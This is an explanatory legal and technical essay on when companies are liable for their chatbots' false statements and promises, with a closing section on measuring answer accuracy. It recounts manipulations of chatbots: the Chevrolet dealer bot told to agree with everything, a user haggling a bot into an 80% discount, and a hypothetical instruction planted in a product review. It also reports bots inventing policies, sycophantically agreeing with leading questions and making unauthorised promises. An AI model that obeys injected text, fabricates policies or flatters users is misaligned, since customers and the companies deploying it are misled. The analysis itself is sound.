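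In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds.

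The first was that the answer did not communicate "actual facts" to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl had repeatedly seen OpenAI's warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* recounts that Riehl also sat on the foundation's board and knew that ChatGPT's training data ended before the lawsuit began. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. In its terms, which AEI quotes, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy and not to rely on it as a "sole source of truth."

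The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a system it knew would make false statements. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, meaning liability however careful the company had been, and that no developer could then operate a language model. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no contrary evidence. The judge treated Walters as a public figure and also found no actual malice, because nobody at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

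Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not get punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The warnings helped OpenAI on two of these points, because they affected how the reader understood the answer and were evidence that the company had taken care. But it is hard to tell how much they would have helped on their own. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance, and says that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. He also notes that a standard of care based on industry practice suits OpenAI, which largely sets that practice, better than smaller companies. A furniture shop, for example, would probably struggle to find an expert to testify that it leads the world in reducing hallucinations.

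### Later American rulings

A year after the Walters decision, American lawyers still expected such claims to be hard to win. *When ChatGPT Lies* (Pope and Levine-Patton, 2026), a survey from June 2026, advised people suing AI companies to look for repeated errors and for proof that the company had known about them. Two plaintiffs who alleged both have since got past a motion to dismiss, an early stage at which the defendant argues that the complaint would fail even if its allegations were true.

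Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complains of 22 outputs from Google's AI between August and October 2025. They contained claims that he had committed sexual assaults, had a criminal record and took part in the attack on the US Capitol. He says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of these outputs appeared. Google argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the outputs, and that the warnings also counted against actual malice.

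On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Judge Meghan Adams could not tell how the warnings were worded, how prominent they had been or which users had seen them, so she put off deciding their effect until the parties had gathered evidence. She pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled only after that stage. She also noted that a plaintiff in Delaware must show that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, but need not prove that the recipient believed it. Riehl's disbelief might therefore have mattered less in Delaware.

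Starbuck is still far from winning. At this stage the judge had to accept his allegations if they were even possibly true. They include an "admission" by Google's AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a number that could be a hallucination. Google conceded, only for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge took no position on that question.

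The other case is in a federal court in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI operative, says Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google argued in January 2026 that the disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed and found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

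Keene complained to Google in May 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint alleges that Google apologised privately but that false Overviews about him continued until late September 2026. If he proves this, the disclaimer should count for much less on fault. A general warning shows that a company knows its system sometimes errs, and the Georgia judge did not consider that knowledge negligent. It is much harder to defend leaving a particular accusation online after its victim has reported it.

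Neither ruling rejects the disclaimer defence, but under both, a company relying on a warning has to prove what the warning said and that the person who read the false answer saw it. For a shop, this means keeping dated records of both the conversations and what its chat window displayed.

### Why the warning failed in Munich

A Munich court also rejected Google's disclaimer defense in a case about AI Overviews that had linked two publishers to scams. The court found that a general notice telling users to verify the answer was not enough, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Munich Court Rules Google Liable for AI Overview Defamation, Disclaimer Defense Rejected*.

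The German cases came out differently from the Georgia one largely because the law is different. Walters lost on three grounds, and two of them concerned fault and damage, which are not required for an injunction like the one in Munich. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors would not have been a defense there, nor would Walters's admission that he had lost nothing. The Hamm injunction did not depend on fault or loss either. But the German orders only required the companies to stop making the statements, while Walters wanted damages, and it is reasonable to require more proof for damages than for an order to correct a falsehood.

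The remaining ground, what the answer meant to its reader, depends on the audience. Riehl was one reader, unusually well informed, and he did not believe what he read. Anyone who searched for either publisher together with the word "scam" could see the Munich summaries, and many of those people were presumably deciding whether to buy from that publisher. They may shop elsewhere because that is easier than investigating the accusation.

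The facts matter too, but only to a limited extent. If Riehl had believed ChatGPT, Walters would have had a better argument on meaning but would still have lost on fault and damage. The two publishers' case in Munich would have been weaker if Google had shown the summaries only to a sceptical journalist, but a German court would still have had no reason to ask how careful Google had been.

Customers using a shop's chatbot are much more like the people searching in Munich than like Riehl. They have no inside knowledge of the shop's returns policy, and they are about to act on the answer. It would also be awkward for the shop to invite questions about returns and then argue that customers should not have believed the reply.

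### What a disclaimer can still do

The modern claim for negligent misrepresentation comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a 1963 case in which a disclaimer protected the defendant. An advertising agency had asked about a client's finances, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The client collapsed and the agency lost money. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that a careless statement could in principle create liability, but the bank won because it had made clear that it accepted no responsibility for the reference.

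Consumers later got more protection. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. By then a statute required such disclaimers to be reasonable. The judges took into account that the buyer had little bargaining power, that paying for a second survey would have been a burden, and that surveyors could insure themselves. A customer asking a chatbot about a return period has even less chance to negotiate. But checking the return policy is less of a burden for her than getting a second survey, and a shop could fairly argue that a clear link to the policy makes its warning more reasonable.

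A specific warning should therefore work better than a general one. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot answers, "I can't confirm return periods for opened mattresses. Please check the mattress policy before you arrange transport." A customer who hires a van anyway will struggle to show that she reasonably relied on the chatbot, because the warning identified the uncertain point and how to check it before she spent any money. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so customers can follow it only by checking everything.

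The best argument for general warnings is that over time they teach people to treat chatbots with caution, as Riehl did. Courts might then expect everyone to check answers more carefully. But companies are also improving their chatbots and encouraging customers to use them instead of the phone line, which gives customers more reason to trust the answers. The argument that users know AI makes mistakes could become less persuasive as the mistakes become rarer.

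### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

The statement "You are chatting with our AI assistant" discloses that no human is writing. Companies sometimes treat it as a disclaimer, but it does not warn customers that an answer may be wrong. Laws increasingly require this disclosure, and complying with them does not excuse a false answer. In Moffatt's case, nobody suggested that an employee had been typing, and the tribunal still found it reasonable to rely on the reply.

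Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required that people interacting directly with an AI system be clearly told that they are doing so, no later than the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

The duty falls on the system's "provider", which under the Act need not be the company that trained the model. A company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. A furniture shop that commissions a chatbot and puts its own brand on it may therefore be the provider. If the shop subscribes to a vendor's finished product, the duty more likely falls on the vendor, although the shop would be unwise to remove the notice.

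American rules vary by state:

- California has since 2019 prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. The law requires an intent to mislead, and a clear disclosure protects the company. The state's newer law on companion chatbots exempts bots used only for customer service.
- Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it when the customer clearly asks. Stricter rules apply to regulated occupations, such as medicine, in high-risk conversations.
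- Maine has since September 2025 required a clear notice whenever a chatbot in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking that it is human. The company's intentions do not matter.

A chatbot that introduces itself as "Emma from customer service" could break Maine's law even if all its answers about returns were correct. Disclosure and accuracy are separate duties, as Utah's chapter shows most clearly. Under that chapter, a company is safe from enforcement of the disclosure rule if its chatbot identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation, but the company still cannot blame the AI if the chatbot misleads the customer about something else.

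### The claims compared

| Claim | Who can bring it | Fault needed | Loss needed | Effect of a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation (common law) | The customer who relied on the answer | Negligence | Yes | Can make reliance unreasonable, especially if specific |
| Injunction against misleading consumers (Germany) | Consumer associations, competitors | None | No | Helps only if it removes the misleading impression |
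| Damages for misleading consumers (Germany) | The misled consumer | Negligence or intent | Yes | As above, and may bear on negligence |
| Order against deceptive practices (US) | FTC | None | No | Can qualify a claim but cannot cure a false one |
| Defamation (US) | The person the statement is about | Negligence, or actual malice for public figures | Usually, though the law sometimes presumes it | Helped defeat Walters; undecided in Starbuck and Keene |
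| Injunction against a damaging falsehood (Germany) | The person or company it is about | None | No | A general notice failed in Munich |

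## Promises, prices and manipulated conversations

If a chatbot's answer binds the company as a contract, the customer can demand what the chatbot promised, not just compensation for losses from relying on it. Contract claims are therefore worth more, which gives some customers a reason to get a chatbot to promise them something.

### How a chatbot's promise becomes a contract

A contract requires an offer and an acceptance. An offer sets out terms that bind the party making it if the other party accepts. Common-law countries also require consideration, meaning that each side must give or promise something in exchange. Courts interpret the words as a reasonable person would have understood them, whatever the speaker privately intended. A company therefore cannot avoid the contract merely by showing that nobody on its staff meant to make the offer.

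KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes a dispute in Utah that fits these rules well. After a technician told Robert Brown that his air conditioner would soon fail again, Brown used his home warranty company's online chat to ask for a new one. He rejected a first proposal that would have cost him $1,800 and asked for the maximum payout of $3,000 to buy and install a unit himself. The reply said the company would proceed with the $3,000 payout "as per your request". When no money came, he phoned, and an employee told him that the company had been using an AI for about a week and that it was "miscommunicating to people", but the company refused to pay.

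Brown seems to have had a good claim. His request was an offer, the reply read like an acceptance, and by taking cash he would have given up his right to a repair or replacement. He said his warranty already allowed the company to pay cash, so the deal would not have looked odd to him. But no court considered the claim. The head of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices in the state. The division did not investigate, but Brown received his cheque after KSL contacted the company.

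In most common-law countries, an advertised price is only an invitation to customers to make an offer. If the furniture shop's chatbot quotes $90 for a $900 sofa, the shop can normally still reject the order, but getting out of the sale is much harder once it has accepted.

Return periods work differently. A customer who reads "60 days" before she buys can argue that it became a term of the sale. One who asks after delivery already has a contract with a 30-day limit, and she gives the shop nothing in exchange for another 30 days. She would have to rely on estoppel, a rule that can hold a company to a promise someone has reasonably acted on. The shop may also point to the 30-day limit in its checkout terms. A court might prefer the specific answer she received to standard terms she probably never read, but American courts often disregard earlier statements if the parties intended their written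 contract to be complete.

A chatbot can also invent a restriction. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing code, found that the software logged them out when they switched computers. One of them emailed the company, and a support bot called "Sam" replied that each subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy, and some customers cancelled before a co-founder apologised for the bot's answer. The invented limit is very unlikely to have changed existing subscriptions, because a company cannot normally change a contract just by announcing a new term. But a customer who believed the bot and paid for a second subscription could have complained that the statement was misleading.

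### Apparent authority

A person's promise on behalf of a company binds the company only if that person had authority to make it. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer has told them they may do. They can also have apparent authority, which English lawyers often call ostensible authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), this requires that the company represented to an outsider, by words or conduct, that the agent had authority, and that the outsider reasonably relied on that representation.

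Suppose the furniture shop puts a new employee at the till but privately tells him not to sell lamps. If he sells one at the marked price, the sale is valid, because customers can see that he works at the till but can't know about the instruction.

A system prompt is also a private instruction. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that companies present chatbots as official customer service under their own brand, and that customers cannot tell which promises the company has authorised. Hinojosa concludes that the company should bear the cost of unauthorised promises because it can supervise and limit the chatbot. Hoyle, an English barrister, reaches a similar conclusion in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a comment on the bereavement fare case. Hoyle thinks the airline would have been responsible even if its chatbot had been a separate person, because putting the chatbot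 on the website gave it apparent authority to answer customers' questions.

Authority to answer questions does not obviously include authority to cut prices. An agent cannot create its own authority by claiming to have it, so the representation of authority has to come from the company's own conduct. If the furniture shop's chatbot writes "I am authorised to give you 80% off", that sentence adds nothing to the customer's case. But the shop gave its chatbot a refund tool, so a customer who has received small refunds through the chat could reasonably believe a promise of a $240 refund, even though the shop has set a $200 limit that she cannot see.

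Hinojosa expects companies to object that such liability would slow innovation, and replies that customers should not have to subsidise innovation. This is a fair answer for ordinary promises about returns and refunds, but it is less convincing for Hinojosa's opening example, in which a customer spent an hour persuading a small British shop's chatbot to give him a discount.

### Whether a chatbot can be an agent

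The main objection to using apparent authority is that an agent has to be a person. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the apparent consensus, although it cites scholars who disagree. It quotes supporters of the consensus, including Bellia, who argues that if bots had actual authority, the relationship would be unrecognisable as agency, and Bayern, who argues that agency law needlessly complicates how courts deal with unexpected acts by algorithms.

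The objection has some force because, unlike a human agent, a chatbot cannot agree to act for someone, owe that person duties, or be made to pay for exceeding its authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends against applying agency law directly to AI agents and uses it as a list of harms to avoid. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says it is uncertain how the established doctrines will adapt.

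A company can make a contract without an agent. Car parks, for example, have long sold tickets through machines. The company makes the offer by setting up the machine for customers to use, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is a person. American statutes on electronic transactions apply the same idea to software. Ohio's version, which the legal database Trellis reproduces, provides that an individual and an "electronic agent" can form a contract. Despite its name, an electronic agent is a tool under these statutes, and the contract is with whoever deploys it.

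The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law takes this approach too in its model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to adopt (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected result alone does not change this. The accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. For a shop's chatbot, all three factors point to the shop.

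English law is less settled. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes legal statements on new technology, considered false statements by chatbots. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the taskforce thinks a company may be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, but that no English court has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement for someone else. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the taskforce's statement is guidance and does not bind courts.

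Treating the chatbot as a tool seems the better theory, because it lets the customer hold the company responsible without pretending that software can consent to anything. Apparent authority is still useful for deciding how far that responsibility extends. If everything a tool produces counts as the company's words, so does a ridiculous promise, and the company needs another rule to avoid being bound by it. Under apparent authority, the customer has to show that it was reasonable to believe the company stood behind the promise. The two theories usually lead to the same result, but they can put the burden of proof on different sides.

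### The Hangzhou judgment

A Chinese court has rejected both theories on the facts before it. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about a college in Yunnan, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, its replies maintained that the answer was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he gave it the college's own admissions information, it produced a reply that acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the app.

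The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. By February 2026 it had not published the full judgment, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), but it had announced the result. The Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), gives four reasons why the promise was not the company's declaration of intent, which is what Chinese law requires for a binding promise:

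- An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot be the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey an intention of its own.
- Neither general social attitudes nor business practice gave Liang reasonable grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- No evidence showed that the company had ever indicated that the AI's output would bind it.

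Liang's claim over the false information failed as well. The court required proof of fault and found none, because the company had displayed clear warnings and used retrieval and other common techniques to improve accuracy. Liang also could not prove that he had missed a chance to apply or suffered any other loss.

This is the clearest ruling so far that an AI's promise does not bind the company behind it. The court's first reason would rule out apparent authority for every chatbot, including one a shop installs to serve its own customers. A company in China could cite the decision with some confidence, although it comes from a court of first instance.

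The other three reasons depend more on the facts. Under the second, a company could still express its intentions through a model, as a furniture shop appears to do when it sets up a chatbot to explain its returns policy. Liang's app answered questions about everything, and the company had no policy of paying users for mistakes, so the app could not have been describing one. In April, 浙江法治报 (2026) reported that lawyers saw the case as somewhat special because Liang had used a general-purpose app and suffered no obvious loss. A common-law court would probably have reached the same result without asking whether an AI can be an agent, since no reasonable person would expect a software company to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a campus.

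The finding on reliance could help companies in other cases. The Hangzhou court thought AI output was too unpredictable for the promise to be reasonably treated as the company's commitment. German judges in Hamm, however, held a beauty clinic responsible for its chatbot's false claims about its doctors. In a judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, they found that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers because people generally see machines as less prone to error than humans. They added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted such answers. The German view seems more realistic for a shop's website, at least for routine questions.

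### Offers that the customer knew were mistaken

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. Then he asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which cost well over $50,000, and said his budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed and added the words he had dictated, but the dealer did not sell him the car.

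Bakke would almost certainly have lost in court. Contract law does not let people enforce an offer they know is a mistake. English courts look mainly at what the customer actually knew, while in the United States it can be enough that the customer had reason to know. Bakke knew the dealer had not decided to sell a Tahoe for a dollar, because he had written the terms himself. A judge might not need the rule on mistake, since a reasonable person would not have thought the offer was serious.

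Courts developed the rule long before chatbots, and they have applied it to automated sales. In 2003 a website in Singapore advertised laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, and the site automatically confirmed the orders. The courts refused to enforce the sales because the buyers knew the price was wrong.

UNCITRAL offers countries an optional version of this rule for automated systems. Under article 8, a customer may not rely on a system's action if the company could not reasonably have expected the action and the customer knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. The first condition could become harder to meet as prompt injection becomes better known. A manipulator might argue that any company running a chatbot in 2026 should expect someone to trick it. A court could avoid that odd result by using the ordinary law of mistake,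 which the article leaves intact.

The British discount is a harder case than the Tahoe, though Hinojosa's only source for it is a Reddit post. The chatbot wasn't authorised to give discounts, but after a customer spent an hour persuading it, it offered 80% off and produced a code. The code didn't work at checkout. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

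Persuading a chatbot should not by itself defeat a customer's claim, because haggling is a normal way of reaching a deal. Brown also haggled with his warranty company's chatbot, turning down one proposal and naming his own figure. But his warranty allowed for a cash payment and $3,000 was a believable amount, whereas small shops rarely sell thousands of pounds' worth of goods at a fifth of the price. The British customer also had a warning when the checkout rejected his code. Someone who won a 10% discount after ten minutes of haggling would have a much better case.

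For the same reason, the rule on mistake gives companies little protection against ordinary hallucinations. It works best when the answer is absurd, but language models tend to produce plausible errors. Customers have no reason to doubt a 60-day return period, because many shops offer one.

### One answer in four conversations

Suppose the furniture shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its chatbot tells a customer considering a $900 sofa that she has 60. She buys the sofa and tries to return it on the 41st day. Whether she gets her money back depends largely on what led the chatbot to give that answer.

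If she simply asked how long she would have to return the sofa, she has a strong claim. The answer counts as the shop's under the Hamm court's reasoning and under article 7 of the model law. She relied on it reasonably, because the shop's chatbot was answering a question about the shop's policy. She did not know of the shop's mistake and had no reason to suspect it. Her main difficulty would be the 30-day limit in the checkout terms, especially if the shop displayed it prominently just before she paid.

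Now suppose she asked a leading question: "I've got 60 days to send it back, haven't I?" Language models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe, so the wording may well have caused the error. The Hamm court expressly left this situation open while discussing what precautions the clinic should have taken, which suggests that a leading question might matter most where liability depends on how careful the business was. The court also did not regard the question about the surgical title as leading merely because it contained the false claim.

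A chatbot's answer to a leading question should still be attributed to the shop, just as a shop assistant's careless yes would be. Reliance depends on why the customer mentioned 60 days. She may have remembered an old policy or confused the shop with a competitor, and it is sensible to use a chatbot to check a belief like that. If she had just read the 30-day rule and was hoping for a better answer, she knew or strongly suspected that the chatbot was wrong, and the shop can use that in its defence. This may be hard to prove, since a log of the conversation does not show which other pages she read.

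The customer's claim should fail if she instructed the chatbot to agree with everything she wrote and then told it that returns were open for 60 days. A court might still attribute the chatbot's words to the shop because they came from its system. But she did not rely on them as information about the shop's policy, since she had supplied them herself and knew that the shop had not decided to give her 60 days. An argument based on apparent authority should also fail, because nothing the shop did could have led her to believe that customers may write their own terms. A consumer protection claim would be equally weak because the answer did not mislead her. To prove what happened, the shop needs to have kept the whole conversation, because a screenshot of the final reply would look just like an answer to a plain question.

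In the last version, the customer asks a plain question, but the chatbot answers "60 days" because a stranger has planted an instruction to say so in a product review she has never seen. The shop can fairly say that the false statement came from an outsider it never hired.

She should still win. The guide to the model law starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system produces. Article 8 covers interference by third parties, but it protects the business only if the other side knew or should have known that something was wrong. Her reliance was as reasonable as if nobody had tampered with the chatbot. The shop can also prevent the problem more easily than she can, for example by keeping reviews out of searches about its returns policy, and it can sue the stranger if it can find him.

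A negligence claim would be harder for her. Enyo Law reports the UK taskforce's view that a company deploying AI is generally unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses it, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. She would have to show that the shop should have guarded against planted instructions, and the shop could respond with evidence of its precautions. In a contract claim, such precautions would not normally excuse the shop from keeping a promise it made to an innocent customer.

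## Measuring whether the answers are correct

Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence that anyone had checked its chatbot's answers. A company can gather such evidence by asking its chatbot questions whose answers the company already knows and counting the mistakes. Mistakes can be hard to count because an answer can be only partly correct, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time.

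### True, grounded, complete and consistent

Testers need to separate four qualities:

- An answer is true if it matches the facts. For a returns question, that means the policy the shop actually applies.
- It is grounded if the documents given to the chatbot support every claim in it.
- It is complete if it contains everything the customer needs before acting on it, such as exceptions and deadlines.
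- A chatbot is consistent if it gives the same answer, in substance, each time someone asks the same question.

A chatbot can give false answers even when its source documents are accurate. In the Hamm case, the clinic's chatbot called its two directors specialists, although the clinic had never done so on its website. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, answers only from official guidance and has made similar mistakes. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) describes asking it whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot answered that no tax would arise, but the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

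The group also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps with heating bills. The chatbot answered no. People have to repay if their total income exceeds £35,000, so the answer was right only for someone with no more than £2,000 of other income. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a customer who read only the first sentence would have missed that.

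An answer can also be incomplete even when every sentence in it is true. The consumer organisation Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income. The reply correctly gave the £1,000 allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline, but left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a childcare answer that omitted an income threshold, and describes this as a harder problem than an obvious hallucination. That seems right, because a customer who can check the claims in an answer still has no reason to look for an exception it left out.

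Consistency is separate from accuracy, since a chatbot can be consistently wrong. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, an American news site, tested New York City's chatbot for business owners. At least once it correctly answered that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, but when ten of the site's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A tester who asked only once and happened to get the correct answer would have passed the chatbot.

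### Building the test

If the furniture shop wants to test its chatbot with 300 questions, it is unlikely to find them ready-made. The public accuracy benchmarks that IMDA recommends, for example, cover Singapore's law and general facts about Singapore and its neighbours.

The shop should start with real questions from its chat logs, emails and phone records. Staff tend to invent tidier questions than a customer, who might write "table came tues, leg wobbly, can i send back". *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that GOV.UK Chat's hallucinations mostly followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions. A shop with no records can have a language model write questions from its documents, as one testing firm did for a road safety chatbot in Singapore's Assurance Pilot. These questions are probably too easy, because the documents contain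 the answers and often the same wording.

The shop should choose the 300 questions at random so that the score estimates how often the chatbot answers customers' questions correctly. It may also want to test rare questions where a wrong answer would be expensive, such as whether a customer can cancel a made-to-measure wardrobe, but those belong in a separate set with its own score.

Next, the shop writes a reference answer to each question with the policy owner, the person responsible for the relevant policy. They list the claims that a good answer must contain and any that would make it unacceptable. Even experienced testers make mistakes at this step, and a chatbot can then fail a test despite answering correctly. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard for a widely used customer-service benchmark, warns that 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks have known faults, including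 incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies.

The shop then adds questions that the chatbot should decline. Some are clearly outside its subject, such as a request for tax advice about a home office. Others seem answerable but aren't, such as a question about when a discontinued shelf will return. The shop also has to count needless refusals, because a chatbot that refused every question would never give a false answer. The testers of Changi Airport's chatbot measured the share of refused requests that it should have been able to answer.

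Finally, the shop asks the live version of the chatbot every question several times, starting a new conversation each time. It saves the retrieved passages with each answer so that it can find out why an answer was wrong.

### Scoring the answers

Many answers mix true and false statements, so testers split them into short claims that are each either right or wrong. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a mattress she has opened. The shop's general returns page allows returns of "any item" within 30 days, but its mattress page excludes opened mattresses. The search component finds only the general page. The chatbot replies that she can return the mattress, that she has 30 days, that the shop will collect it free of charge and that refunds take up to five working days.

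| Claim | True? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| She can return an opened mattress | No, the mattress page excludes it | Yes, the general page accepts "any item" |
| The return period is 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| The shop collects returns free of charge | Yes, the policy owner confirms it | No, none of the retrieved passages mentions collection |
| Refunds take up to five working days | Yes | Yes |

The shop can calculate three scores from a table like this:

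- Claim-level accuracy = true claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- Groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- Completeness = required claims that the answer contains ÷ all claims that the reference answer requires

Accuracy and groundedness are both 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, but a different claim fails each measure. If the reference answer requires only the rule about opened mattresses, completeness is zero.

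An accuracy of 75% overstates how useful this answer is, because the other three claims don't help a customer who cannot return her mattress. A chatbot could also raise its claim-level accuracy by adding true but irrelevant sentences to its replies. The shop should therefore also count how many whole answers contain every required claim and no false one. The AI Verify Foundation, which ran the Singapore pilot, gives the example of a colonoscopy report summary that gets nearly everything right but can be worthless if it states the wrong number of polyps.

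The foundation also found that "faithfulness", a common name for groundedness, has two meanings. Some tools check that the documents support each claim, while others check only that the documents do not contradict it. The claim about free collection would fail the first check but pass the second. A shop that buys a testing tool needs to know which check it uses, because the looser one misses invented claims about anything the documents do not cover.

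### Testing retrieval separately

The mattress answer went wrong before the model wrote a word. To catch such errors, testers compare the passages that the search component returned with those the question needed:

- Retrieval precision = relevant passages returned ÷ all passages returned
- Retrieval recall = relevant passages returned ÷ all relevant passages in the documents

Suppose a full answer about the mattress needed three passages: the general rule, the mattress exception and the timing of refunds. The search component returned five passages, including the general rule and the timing of refunds but not the mattress exception. Its precision was 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, and its recall was 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. The missing mattress exception explains the false claim.

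The shop could raise recall by having the search component return more passages, but the extra material may distract the model. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer-service agents for an imaginary bank with 698 documents. When the models were given all the documents at once, which guarantees perfect recall, the best ones completed about 12% of the tasks. The best result with a search tool was 25.5%.

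Testers can skip the search and give the model exactly the right passages to see whether it uses them. If the answer becomes correct, the search was at fault. When Shi and colleagues did this, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 24.7% with its best search method to 39.7%. Better search would have helped, but the model still failed about 60% of the tasks even when it had all the necessary documents.

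### How much a score proves

Suppose the shop's chatbot correctly answers 288 of 300 random questions, or 96%. A different 300 questions would probably have given a slightly different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. The Wilson method works well for scores near 100%. For a score p on n questions, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

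(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 288 correct answers out of 300, this gives a range of about 93.1% to 97.7%. If the vendor's contract promises 95% accuracy, the test has not shown that the chatbot achieves it, even though it scored 96%.

Small tests are much less precise. In March 2024 a Washington Post columnist put 16 questions to the tax chatbots of TurboTax and H&R Block, and found that TurboTax's was wrong or unhelpful on more than half. If it failed on nine, the interval for its failure rate runs from about 33% to 77%. The columnist also chose the questions, so they may have been harder than customers' usual questions. The test was good evidence that people should not rely on the chatbot for their tax returns, but it was not a reliable measure of how often the chatbot was wrong.

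A chatbot with a perfect test score may also still give wrong answers. One that fails on 1% of questions has about a 5% chance of answering 300 random questions without a mistake (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A perfect score on 300 questions is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about 500 wrong answers a month for a chatbot that answers 50,000 questions a month.

Detecting very rare failures requires a very large number of test prompts. In the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts. The correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

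### Running the same question again

If each run has the same chance p of being correct and the runs are independent, the chance of k correct runs in a row is p^k. At 96% per run, eight runs are all correct only about 72% of the time.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Two chatbots could both score 96% on the shop's 300 questions, one because it has a 4% chance of error on every question, and the other because it always fails on the same 12 and never on the rest. Over eight runs, the first would answer about 216 questions correctly every time, and the second would answer 288. The shop could not tell them apart from a single run, although they need different repairs. The first is slightly unreliable on every question, while the second probably lacks a few pages or has some wrong ones, which the shop can correct.

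Testers therefore measure pass^k, the chance that a chatbot completes a task in all of k independent attempts. If it answers a question correctly in six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 pairs of runs contain two correct answers, so pass^2 for that question is 54%. The tester averages this figure over all the questions. Repeating questions does not enlarge the sample of questions, so the 2,400 answers from eight runs of 300 questions still cover only 300 of the things customers ask.

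Consistency scores need to be read together with accuracy, because an agent that fails the same task every time is perfectly consistent on it. The least accurate of the 13 agents on Princeton's airline leaderboard succeeded 21.3% of the time and had the most consistent outcomes.

### Model judges

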